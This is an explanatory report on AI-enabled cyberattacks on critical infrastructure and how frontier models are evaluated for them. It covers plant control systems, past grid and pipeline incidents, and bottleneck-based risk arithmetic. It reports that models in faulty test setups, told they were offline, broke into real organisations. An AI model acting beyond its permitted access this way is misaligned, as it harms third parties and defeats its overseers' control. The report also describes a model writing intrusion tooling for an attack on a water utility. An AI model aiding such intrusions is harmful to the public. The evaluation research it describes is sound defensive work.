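# AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and how frontier developers test for them

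## The basics of infrastructure, control systems and AI agents

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, fuel, health care, telecoms and payments. All of them depend on computers, which attackers have been breaking into since at least the 1990s. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, an AI model does part of the attacker's work, such as finding a flaw in a program, writing code to exploit it, or guiding an intrusion from one machine to the next. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, test new models for these abilities, and so do a few government bodies.

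Infrastructure companies use information technology (IT) for email, billing and records, and operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. The US government lists sixteen critical sectors, from dams to banking, and all of them use OT. The sectors also depend on each other. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a standard reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how the loss of a microwave link that carries a grid operator's control signals could force a large generator offline, unbalance the grid and cause a blackout that also stops water treatment and fuel pipelines.

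### A small water works

An imaginary water works serves one small town. A pump lifts water from a well to a tank on a hill, and a smaller pump adds chlorine on the way. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that switches pumps, valves, breakers or motors according to a stored program. The PLC compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and starts the well pump when the level falls too low. The level rises, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a control loop. The sensors, the PLC, the pumps and the software that supervises them make up the industrial control system, which is the part of operational technology (OT) that measures and controls a physical process.

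An operator monitors the works on a screen called a human-machine interface, which shows levels, flows and alarms. The operator can also use it to change a set point or start a pump manually. Because the tank is a few miles from the control room, a radio link carries readings and commands between them. A system that lets one control room run scattered sites in this way is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Pipelines, power grids and railways use it too. The programmable logic controller (PLC) that runs the pump does not need the screen, so the pump keeps cycling if the screen goes blank, but nobody can see whether it is cycling correctly.

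There is also a safety system, whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. At the water works, it might be a second chlorine sensor with its own switch, which cuts power to the dosing pump if the concentration gets too high, whatever the PLC is doing. Larger and more formal versions mostly protect chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants. A safety system is useful because it is independent, so a fault or an intruder in the PLC should not affect it. According to NIST, engineers historically kept safety systems physically and logically separate from the control system, but some modern designs let the two communicate. This is convenient but makes the safety system less independent.

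The utility's office has ordinary PCs for email and billing. The manager wants pumping figures for a monthly report, and the firm that installed the control system wants to log in remotely when something breaks at night, so the office network is connected to the plant network. Older plants often had no such connection. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, date the change to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and write that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Khan, Volpatto and colleagues, in *Cyber Range for Industrial Control Systems (CR-ICS) for Simulating Attack Scenarios*, add that software has replaced simple electromechanical parts, which makes it much harder for engineers to check a plant for flaws. The usual advice is to put firewalls and a buffer zone between the two networks, so that no traffic passes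 straight through, and to give staff separate passwords for each. How far an intruder in the office network can get depends a good deal on whether the utility has done this.

### How plant computers differ from office computers

Much of the equipment at the water works would be unfamiliar to an IT specialist, partly because of its age. NIST puts the working life of office equipment at three to five years and that of operational technology (OT) at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. Some OT runs operating systems whose makers no longer issue patches. When a patch does exist, both the vendor and the plant's owner need to test it. The owner then has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, because the town still needs water while the controller restarts.

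Offices and plants also have different priorities. An office's first concern is keeping outsiders from reading or altering data such as its payroll. A plant puts human safety first, then keeping the process running, with secrecy well behind. Locking an account after five wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but at a plant it would be dangerous if an operator's screen locked during a chlorine alarm. Many of the protocols that plant devices use to exchange readings and commands also don't check who is sending them, so a computer that can reach the PLC over the network may be able to control it.

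Plant equipment can also fail when it receives messages that an office computer would handle easily. NIST keeps a list of such accidents. Office technicians routinely run ping sweeps, which send a short message to every address on a network to find out which devices reply. On one plant network, a sweep made a nine-foot robotic arm swing through 180 degrees while its controller was on standby. In a chip factory, another sweep froze a production system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. Consultants testing a natural gas utility's office network strayed into a part connected to the control system and locked up the control system, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. Updates can also cause damage. In 2008, the restart after an update to a single computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia wiped data from the control system. The safety systems treated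 the missing data as a fall in cooling water, and the plant was down for 48 hours.

These accidents explain why defenders cannot scan and patch a plant the way they would an office. They also suggest that an intruder, human or AI, could stop a process by mistake. Causing a chosen or lasting effect is harder, because the intruder has to account for the physics of the process. Khan and colleagues give the example of a gas turbine. An intruder who overworks the turbine can falsify the power reading on the operator's screen, but the fuel valve position and exhaust temperature also change, and an alert operator may notice. At the water works, a full tank keeps the taps running for a while after the pump stops.

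### Flaws, exploits and the course of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. A factory-set password that nobody changed is one example. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a correction the maker issues to remove the vulnerability. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in the water works' remote-login server to its maker, and the maker publishes a patch. Anyone can then study the patch to learn where the flaw was, while the water works remains vulnerable until it installs the patch at its next planned outage. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists and updating promptly does not protect a utility against it.

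Intrusions tend to follow a common sequence, which security specialists call a kill chain. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a US consultancy that sells cyber services, divides it into seven stages. The attacker gathers information about the target, then gets in, perhaps through the remote-login server or with a password that an employee typed into a fake web page. This first working access to the network is called the foothold. The attacker makes sure it will survive a restart, collects more passwords, and raises their privileges from ordinary user to administrator. They then move from machine to machine (lateral movement) until they reach their objective, which in Booz Allen's scheme is typically control of the whole office network. An attacker who wants to cut off the town's water must still cross into the plant network, find the PLC and work out what it controls.

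### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own it can write a command but cannot run it. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. To build one, programmers add a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and the model writes a request to use one of them. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out. The budget is usually a limit on the total number of tokens the model reads and writes during the attempt. With a larger token budget, an agent can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes, but the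 attempt costs more.

Describing what a model can do therefore requires specifying its scaffold, tools and budget. Booz Allen argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk for this reason, and that evaluators should assess the whole system, including how much autonomy it has. Booz Allen sells cyber services and so has some interest in finding large risks, but its argument seems right, because a model that cannot break into anything without tools perhaps can with a command line.

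Many of these agents do ordinary software work. When a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a crash, it reads the code, finds the faulty line, writes an input that triggers the crash, corrects the line, and runs the input again to confirm the fix. If a security flaw causes the crash, an agent that stops before correcting the line has produced the beginnings of an exploit. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, makes the same point about finding vulnerabilities, which helps attackers break in and defenders patch. An engineer at the water works and a criminal abroad could give an agent nearly the same instructions for examining the remote-login server, though only the engineer would have permission. Removing the dangerous part of this skill while keeping the useful part seems difficult,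 so developers rely on safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit harmful use.

### Who tests the models

Developers do much of the testing themselves because they have access to the model before anyone else. They also have a commercial interest in the result, which is one reason for outsiders to test the model too.

Some of the outside testers are contractors, such as Irregular, a security firm that has run cyber tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that errors in setting up Irregular's test environments left models connected to the open internet, and that models from all three companies then compromised real systems. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents. Its models had been told they had no internet access, and they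 got into real organisations by basic means such as weak passwords. Irregular stressed that no model had broken out of a closed environment.

In Britain, a government body called the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models. It consults the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, when building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can safely attempt a complete attack. The models tested in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) ran with their cyber safeguards switched off. Such results measure what a model can do, which may be much more than a member of the public could get it to do.

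The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though much of its published work carries an earlier name. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 model assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had all voluntarily agreed to let it examine models before release. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the center's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and said it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its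 research. NIST, its parent agency, has since issued a draft of the center's guidance on measuring uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other means available. The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

An assessor at any of these organizations who is judging whether a new model could help someone attack a water utility must answer several questions in order. How could an intrusion cut off the water supply? Which obstacles would the model remove for an attacker, and does evidence from real attacks support that answer? How much capability is too much? Which tests, from single puzzles to simulations of whole networks and plants, would detect that capability, and did the testers elicit everything the model can do? If the model is that capable, who should have access to it, and with what safeguards? How long will utilities need to fix the gaps in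 their security?

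## Tracing how an intrusion becomes a loss of service

An intrusion into a utility's office computers does not by itself interrupt the water supply, but past incidents show five ways an intrusion can lead to a loss of service. The intruder can operate the equipment directly. The intruder can also interfere with the safety system or with what the operator sees. The company may shut down its own plant as a precaution. A fault in one widely used program can stop many companies at once, and a failure in one sector can stop another that depends on it.

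These incidents vary widely in size. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC (the North American electricity industry's center for sharing threat information) and SANS (a security training institute), offers a way to measure power cuts by how many customers and how much equipment they affect, and by how long full restoration takes. The same two measures work for disruptions to water, fuel and hospitals.

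### Operating the equipment directly

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by attacking three regional distribution companies within half an hour of each other. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut.

The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months before the attack. Employees had opened emailed documents and allowed them to run macros, small programs inside a document, which installed malware. The intruders collected passwords on the office networks and used them to log in to the control networks through the companies' own remote-access connections, which apparently required only a password. E-ISAC and SANS found no exploit code in the incident. The harder work was learning three different control systems, one at each company. On the day of the attack, the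 intruders took over the operators' workstations and locked the operators out. They opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect a substation to the lines it feeds, and took at least 27 substations offline.

Much of the rest of the attack was meant to slow the repair. The intruders wiped workstations and corrupted the devices that carry commands to the substations, so that operators could not restore power remotely even after recovering the control room. E-ISAC and SANS call this "blowing the bridges". At one company the intruders also set the backup power supply to switch off, and they flooded a call center with thousands of calls. The intruders caused the outage itself by using the same software the operators used every day. Early press accounts wrongly blamed the malware.

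Even so, power came back within hours. At one company the substations were off for three hours, and SecurityWeek reports that the longest outages lasted six. The companies were able to switch to manual operation because their staff still knew how to run the grid that way. Repairing the control systems took much longer, and two months later the companies were still operating under constraints. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and reached a small share of consumers, but they expect the three companies would rate it as high or critical.

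On December 17, 2016, a second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. It centered on one transmission substation, part of the high-voltage network that feeds local networks. In 2015, the intruders had opened breakers by hand through the operators' screens. Analysts link the 2016 attack to malware known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, which could send the breaker commands itself. Two security firms analyzed it; one stated that it caused the outage, and the other thought this highly probable. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rated its involvement three out of five, "possibly true", because the grid operator had never confirmed finding the malware. That caution seems fair, but the evidence is fairly strong, since one of the malware's two activation dates was the date of the outage.

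E-ISAC and SANS point out that an intruder who had got that far could probably have opened the breakers with tools already on the network. They think the attack may have been a test or a demonstration. Such malware would be more useful in an attack on ten or twenty substations, because parts of it could map the equipment around them without an operator guiding each step.

### Disabling the safety system or the operator's view

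In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the controllers that run its safety system and installed malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram them. The intruders could have used it to disable the safety system and then pushed the process into a dangerous state.

The attempt failed because the attackers made an error. The controllers detected an inconsistency in their own programs and, as designed, shut the plant down. Nobody was hurt, but the owner lost production and has published little about how long it stopped. Investigators looking into the shutdown found the malware. The outcome owed much to the fail-safe design but also to luck, because without the error the malware might have stayed in place until the plant needed its safety system.

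Disabling a safety system does harm only if something else goes wrong, by chance or because the attacker causes it, so this route takes at least two steps. The 2016 attackers in Ukraine may have planned a similar sequence. They tried and failed to disable protective relays, which detect a fault on a power line and disconnect it before the equipment burns. Joe Slowik, a researcher at the industrial security firm Dragos, argues that the power cut was meant as the first step toward an attack on transmission equipment that had lost its protection. If he is right, the attackers wanted to do far more harm than the hour-long outage they caused, since replacing a large transformer can take many months.

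Losing the operator's view is usually less serious. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that a loss of communications does not automatically stop power equipment but does prevent operators from monitoring and controlling it remotely. At the imaginary water works, someone would drive out to read the gauge on the tank. One utility can do this for a few days, but it becomes much harder with hundreds of unstaffed sites, or when a second fault occurs that nobody can see. A falsified view is worse than a blank one because the operator has no reason to send anyone, although other readings may reveal the deception, as in Khan and colleagues' gas turbine example.

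### Shutting down as a precaution

Colonial Pipeline supplies about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021, a criminal group called DarkSide used an exposed remote-access password to get into its office network. *Implementation of an ICS Ransomware Testbed* (Spirito, King and colleagues, 2023) describes what followed. The group stole data, and a day later it released ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The ransomware disabled the accounting and billing systems. Colonial then shut down the pipeline to keep the ransomware from spreading.

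The pipeline was down for about five days, and deliveries took several more to return to normal. Panic buying emptied many filling stations in the Southeast. The US government declared an emergency and relaxed the limits on fuel truck drivers' working hours, which let trucks carry some of the fuel. The damage was limited mainly because the pumps and valves were intact, so Colonial had to check and restart its systems but not rebuild anything.

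Stopping was reasonable for a company that could not tell how far the intruders had got. Colonial may also have had a commercial reason, since a pipeline company that cannot bill for its deliveries has trouble operating. Either way, the attackers needed no knowledge of pipelines to cause the shutdown. A company that can show its plant network is separate from its office network has less reason to stop, so the firewalls and separate passwords described in the first section also affect how long customers go without fuel.

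Attacks of this kind are common. Spirito and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2022, when US critical infrastructure organizations made 870 complaints about ransomware. Fourteen of the sixteen sectors had at least one attack. Health care had the most, with 210, while energy had 15 and water had 3. The figures leave out victims who never complained, and most of the attacks did not become public emergencies. Hospitals are a special case because they keep patient records and laboratory results on ordinary office computers, and care suffers as soon as those stop. An assessor who looks only for a model's skill with industrial equipment would miss most of the attacks that infrastructure organizations have suffered.

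### One supplier and thousands of victims

In June 2017, attackers hid malware called NotPetya in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. The malware spread through each company's network by itself and made computers unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no working way to restore the files. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion worldwide.

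The shipping company Maersk had an office in Ukraine that used the program. Within hours, Maersk lost most of its computers, and port terminals on several continents could not process containers. Its staff worked from paper and personal phones during the ten days it took to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. They found one surviving copy of the central directory of users and machines in Ghana, where a local power cut had disconnected the server before the malware arrived.

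An accident in July 2024 gives an idea of how large this kind of failure can get. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for a program that protects computers against intruders, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers could not start up to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. It took about ten days to restore nearly all of them. This was a favorable case because no data was lost, CrowdStrike knew the cause, and nobody was trying to obstruct the repair. An attacker who controlled the same update channel could have erased the disks.

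Companies can also share a weakness without sharing a supplier if they set up their equipment the same way. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* describes this problem at wind and solar farms, where standard configurations let an attacker repeat one attack at many sites. The farms are numerous, their owners build them on tight budgets, and many are too small for the security rules that apply to large power stations.

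### When one sector fails another

On February 24, 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers wiped tens of thousands of modems belonging to customers of a satellite internet network run by Viasat, an American company. The likely target was Ukrainian communications. In Germany, a maintenance company lost contact with about 5,800 wind turbines that it monitored over the same network. The turbines kept generating automatically, so no electricity customer noticed. Reconnecting them took weeks because technicians had to replace modems at the sites.

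The most damaging failures to spread from one sector to another have been accidents. During a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, power cuts stopped equipment that produced and moved natural gas. Some gas-fired power stations then ran short of fuel, which made the power shortage worse. More than 4.5 million people lost electricity, some for days, and many also lost safe drinking water. The cold itself caused most of the damage to both systems, so an attacker would have to cause comparable damage or strike when the weather had already caused it.

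Dependence on a few large technology companies also links sectors. Pendleton and colleagues point to large outages at cloud companies, on which banks, hospitals and utilities all rely. They also note that AI services need power, water and telecoms, while the operators of those systems are starting to rely on AI, so a failure on either side could disrupt the other. Their warning is plausible, but the dependence they describe is still growing, and the outages they mention were much milder than the one in Texas.

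### Poland, December 2025

Recent attacks in Poland involved several of these routes but did not cause a blackout. On December 29, 2025, in freezing weather, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

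At the farms, the intruders got in through remote-access devices that required only a password. They then used factory-set passwords to damage the controllers that let the regional grid operator monitor and control each site. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but continued to generate electricity. CERT Polska thinks the intruders could also have interrupted generation with the access they had. Their route into the grid operator's own network was narrower, because Polish operators usually require farms to communicate with them over a simple serial link.

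The large heat and power plant was a more dangerous target. The intruders had spent months inside its network, stealing passwords and looking for control systems. On the day of the attack, they started a wiper, a program that destroys files, on more than 100 computers. Security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped it. The intruders then tried a modified version, which also failed. At the manufacturing company they used a different wiper, and CERT Polska believes a language model wrote part of it.

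Months later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reported an attack on a second heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 people. At this plant, the intruders did stop the process. They had moved from one of the wind farms into a private mobile data network that the grid operator used to communicate with remote equipment. There they found a controller at the plant that still had its factory-set password. They studied the plant's network for a week, then stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down.

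No customer lost heat or electricity. The plant's operators reset the PLCs and reloaded the programs from backups, starting at about 7:30 in the morning, while the intruders were still in the network. The operators did not know they were under attack. They assumed a contractor had made a mistake, because maintenance was under way that day. Recovery was quick because they had backups and people on site who could load them. The reset also erased logs, which slowed the investigation, but it was surely the right choice with half a town's heating at stake.

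Officials have disagreed about how close Poland came to a blackout. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk, according to Dragos, while a senior minister called it "very close", as The Record reported. In *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (July 2026), the UK government blamed Russia's security service, the FSB, and said 500,000 people could have lost electricity. That figure is close to the number of customers the larger plant heats, so it may refer to those customers rather than to a grid failure. CERT Polska stated that losing the output of all 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilized the Polish power system at the time.

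### Why grids survive single losses

A grid has to produce as much electricity as its customers use at every moment. In Europe, large generators turn in step with each other at a speed that gives 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz (Hz). If a power station suddenly disconnects, the remaining generators have to supply more power than their steam or water is putting in. The difference comes out of the energy of their spinning rotors, so the rotors slow down and the frequency falls. The initial rate of fall, in hertz per second, is

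f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power lost, and S is the total capacity of the generators that are running. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the rotors could supply full output from their motion alone. H × S is therefore the energy stored in the rotors. The 2 is there because the energy of a rotor depends on the square of its speed, so a rotor that loses one percent of its energy loses only about half a percent of its speed.

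For example, a hypothetical grid with S = 30 GW and H = 4 seconds stores 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy in its rotors. If it loses a 1.5 GW power station, the frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1.5 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.31 Hz per second. If nothing responded, the frequency would fall by 1 Hz, to 49 Hz, in 3.2 seconds. Grids in continental Europe begin to disconnect customers automatically at 49 Hz, to keep the frequency from falling so far that power stations disconnect to protect their equipment.

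Operators pay for reserves that respond to the shortfall, such as batteries and power stations that run below full output. Suppose that this grid has 1.5 GW of reserves and that they come in steadily over four seconds. The average shortfall during those seconds is 0.75 GW, so the rotors give up 3 gigawatt-seconds of energy. The frequency stops falling at about 49.4 Hz, and nobody loses power. Grid operators plan for the failure of their largest single power station or connection, so they are usually prepared for an attack that disables only one.

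If three such stations disconnect at the same moment, the frequency falls by about 0.94 Hz per second and drops below 49 Hz after little more than a second, when only about a quarter of the reserve power has come online. Even the full reserves would cover only a third of the loss. The grid would have to cut off many customers to keep supplying the rest, and even that might fail. If the same three stations failed on three different days, the reserves would handle each failure. The calculation is slightly optimistic because it ignores the inertia lost when the stations' spinning rotors disconnect.

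ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the capacity of the Polish farms at about 1.2 GW, roughly 5 percent of the country's output. In the invented grid, losing that much would make the frequency fall by 0.25 Hz per second. But Poland belongs to the synchronized grid of continental Europe, which is many times larger and has reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW. In a grid ten times the size of the invented one, with the same inertia constant, the frequency would fall by 0.025 Hz per second. Humphreys (2024) explains in *Attacks on Ukraine’s Electric Grid*, written for the US Congress, that a larger synchronized system can smooth out sudden changes in supply and demand more easily.

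The frequency calculation treats a grid as one pool of energy, but a sudden loss can also overload nearby lines. Growth in wind and solar power can also reduce a grid's inertia, because most wind turbines and all solar panels connect through electronics and add little or none. If H fell from 4 seconds to 2 in the invented grid, losing 1.5 GW would make the frequency fall twice as fast. An analyst quoted by Cyber Daily warns that such losses become harder to cover when fewer thermal power stations are available, as in countries like Australia that get half or more of their power from renewables. Batteries offset part of the problem because they can respond in a fraction of a second.

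### Three grades of harm

To judge how much a model matters, an assessor needs to know which grade of harm it could help an attacker reach. The mildest grade is a nuisance, which causes the operator expense and stress but doesn't interrupt customers' service. All of the Polish attacks on energy sites ended this way. Causing a nuisance requires access to something the operator can work around, and many people already have the skills to get it.

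In a local outage, customers in one area, or customers of one company, lose service until crews restore it. The attacker has to stop the equipment that serves them, or alarm its owner into shutting it down, for longer than local reserves and backups last. A water tank might last a day, and a hospital's generator runs until its fuel is gone. The grid stores almost no electricity, so opening breakers in Ukraine cut power immediately, but crews can also close breakers by hand quickly. The Colonial Pipeline shutdown was also a local outage, although it affected a large part of the United States.

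Destabilization means the failure spreads well beyond the equipment the attacker touched, or lasts so long that people can no longer manage without the service. None of the cyberattacks described here destabilized a national grid. An attacker could do so by removing more supply at once than the reserves can replace. Otherwise, the attacker would need to repeatedly undo repairs or damage equipment that takes months to replace.

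The war in Ukraine shows how much persistence it takes to cause a prolonged loss of service. According to Humphreys, Russian cyberattacks caused limited, short interruptions in some cases, while repeated missile and drone strikes on substations and large transformers brought the grid to the brink of collapse. The average household spent a total of five weeks without electricity between October 10 and the end of December 2022. Operators still prevented a complete collapse, helped by stockpiled spare parts and their practice at running equipment manually when they could not see all of it. Humphreys doubts that the United States is as well prepared, since exercises there often start from a fully working grid rather than one that previous attacks have already weakened.

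Attacking many sites at once also takes much more work, unless the sites are alike. At the Polish farms, the intruders automated at least part of the destruction, which worked on equipment with the passwords they expected but failed on operator computers with different ones. At the smaller heat and power plant, the intruders needed a week of study, and some of their attempts still failed because they had not learned enough about the equipment. To stop fifty differently built plants at once, they would have needed about fifty such weeks of preparation, and so either many more skilled people or a way to automate the study.

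## Finding which obstacles to an attack a model removes

An assessor has to find out what holds attackers back before deciding whether a model's new ability matters. At the smaller Polish heat and power plant, for example, the controller still had its factory-set password, so a model that wrote convincing phishing emails would have helped the intruders very little. They would have gained a great deal from one that could do a week's study of a plant in an hour.

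### Pricing each stage of an attack

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a method called bottleneck analysis. Evaluators find the stages of an attack that take the most resources, then test whether a model reduces the resources those stages require. The researchers began with more than 12,000 cases of attackers trying to use AI, catalogued by Google's threat analysts. Many of the requests were mundane, such as looking up known vulnerabilities, researching a target or getting help with a script.

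They used these cases and records of past incidents to choose seven typical attack chains: phishing, malware, zero-day attacks, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting traffic between two computers, and two ways of exploiting flaws in websites. None of the seven is specific to industrial equipment. The cases also show what attackers tried, not what worked, and they leave out anyone whose use of AI Google could not see.

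The team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of each stage of thirteen major attacks since 2010, including the 2015 power cut in Ukraine, NotPetya, and Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. The experts estimated how many days a moderately skilled Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI, and any other costs. The team counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of the total cost.

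Building the malware or exploit was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and accounted for 36 percent of the cost on average. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19 percent. Installing malware on the victim's machines accounted for only 3 percent.

These averages are at best a rough guide to an attack on a plant, because eight of the thirteen attacks were espionage or data theft. The 2015 attack in Ukraine showed that intruders may need no exploit and may instead spend their effort learning the control systems. The averages also measure difficulty by how long a stage takes a Google expert, but a novice may be unable to complete a two-week stage however long they spend on it.

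The team then gave 50 unpublished security puzzles to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of the time, with a limit of 30 commands per puzzle. The model solved 11, including 1 of the 12 hardest. The team concluded that models mostly made attackers faster and did not yet give them breakthrough abilities.

Newer models have surpassed that result. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in Cybench, a widely used set of security puzzles, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex cyber range built by Britain's AI Security Institute (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Several stronger models have come out since. Bottleneck analysis itself has held up better because it starts from the resources an attack requires. Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to measuring inflation with a basket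 of goods, which has to be priced again as the market changes.

### The arithmetic of a weak stage

Suppose an attack has five stages. The attacker has a 0.5 chance of getting through each of four stages and a 0.02 chance of getting through the fifth, which might be making the physical process do something harmful. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁴ × 0.02 = 0.00125, or 1 time in 800.

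A model that raises the weak stage's chance of success from 0.02 to 0.2 improves the odds of the whole attack to 1 in 80. A model that raises one of the other stages from 0.5 to 0.9 improves them only to 1 in 444. The attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so improving a stage that already works half the time can at most double it, while improving the weak stage could in principle multiply it by fifty.

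Testing only the weak stage would still be a mistake, because moderate help at all the other stages can add up to as much as a large gain there. A model that raised the chance of success at each of the four easier stages to 0.9 would bring the overall odds to 1 in 76, slightly better than the tenfold gain at the weak stage would.

The number of attempts matters too. An attacker who tries 800 similar utilities, with a 1 in 800 chance of success at each, should expect one success on average, even if the model improves no single stage of the attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reviews risk models that divide AI's contribution into four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely each step is to work, and how much harm a successful attack does. These factors multiply, so doubling all four would multiply expected harm by sixteen.

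These calculations assume that the stages are independent, and usually they are not. Suppose half of all utilities are neglected, and each of the four easier stages succeeds against them nine times in ten. The other half are well run, and each of those stages succeeds one time in ten. The average at every stage is still 0.5, but the chance of passing all four is now the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, which is about 0.33 instead of 0.06. The whole attack then succeeds 1 time in 152 instead of 1 in 800. This seems more realistic, since a utility that never changed one password has probably left others unchanged.

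*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) partly addresses the problem by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one did. In the example, an attacker who has passed one step is probably inside a neglected utility, so the chance of passing the next is 0.82. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.82 three times gives 0.28, which is close to the true 0.33. The estimate is slightly low because an attacker who has passed two steps is even more likely to be inside a neglected utility, which raises the chance of passing later steps above 0.82. Dependence between steps can also work against the attacker, as when a noisy early step alerts the defenders and ruins the later ones.

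AI adds another dependence between the stages of an attack, because one model may help at every stage, and a better model then improves several at once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without AI, then has experts judge how far a given benchmark score would change each factor. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists Cybench as one of the two main benchmarks in such work. Mythos has solved all of Cybench, so the benchmark can no longer separate the strongest models. It also doesn't test work on industrial equipment. The figures for the stages inside a plant rest mostly on the experts' judgment.

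### Seven obstacles

Plants contain equipment that few outsiders have seen. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks says that attackers once might have had to obtain a device or study its manuals. A model can read the manuals for them and answer questions. It cannot supply unpublished facts, such as which of the PLC's outputs runs the chlorine pump at the imaginary water works, so an intruder has to get those from the plant itself.

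Finding flaws used to take rare skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that an expert can take months to discover one zero-day. Meserole cites researchers at Berkeley who used early-2025 models to find 15 zero-days in open-source programs. Much plant software is closed-source, but that may protect it less than it seems. In *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site CBINEWS, former US National Cyber Director Chris Inglis points out that many weaknesses lie in how owners configure their equipment, and that ordinary models can find these without the source code.

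How much this matters depends on the plant's existing defenses. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell, a former official of the US cyber defense agency CISA, as saying that much of what he has seen in attacks on operational technology (OT) needed nothing novel. An attacker's zero-day leaves a utility worse off if it has fixed its passwords and separated its networks, but hardly so if it already has a system on the internet with a default password.

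So far, models have most clearly reduced the need for skilled labor. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into Mexican government organizations, including a water utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a 17,000-line program, written entirely by Claude, for searching the victims' networks and moving through them. Claude revised the program during the intrusion whenever something failed. Dragos estimates that this cut the work of building tools from days or weeks to hours. The techniques were all public, so Claude mainly saved programming time rather than replacing an expert's ingenuity. People still had to choose the victims and obtain accounts and servers.

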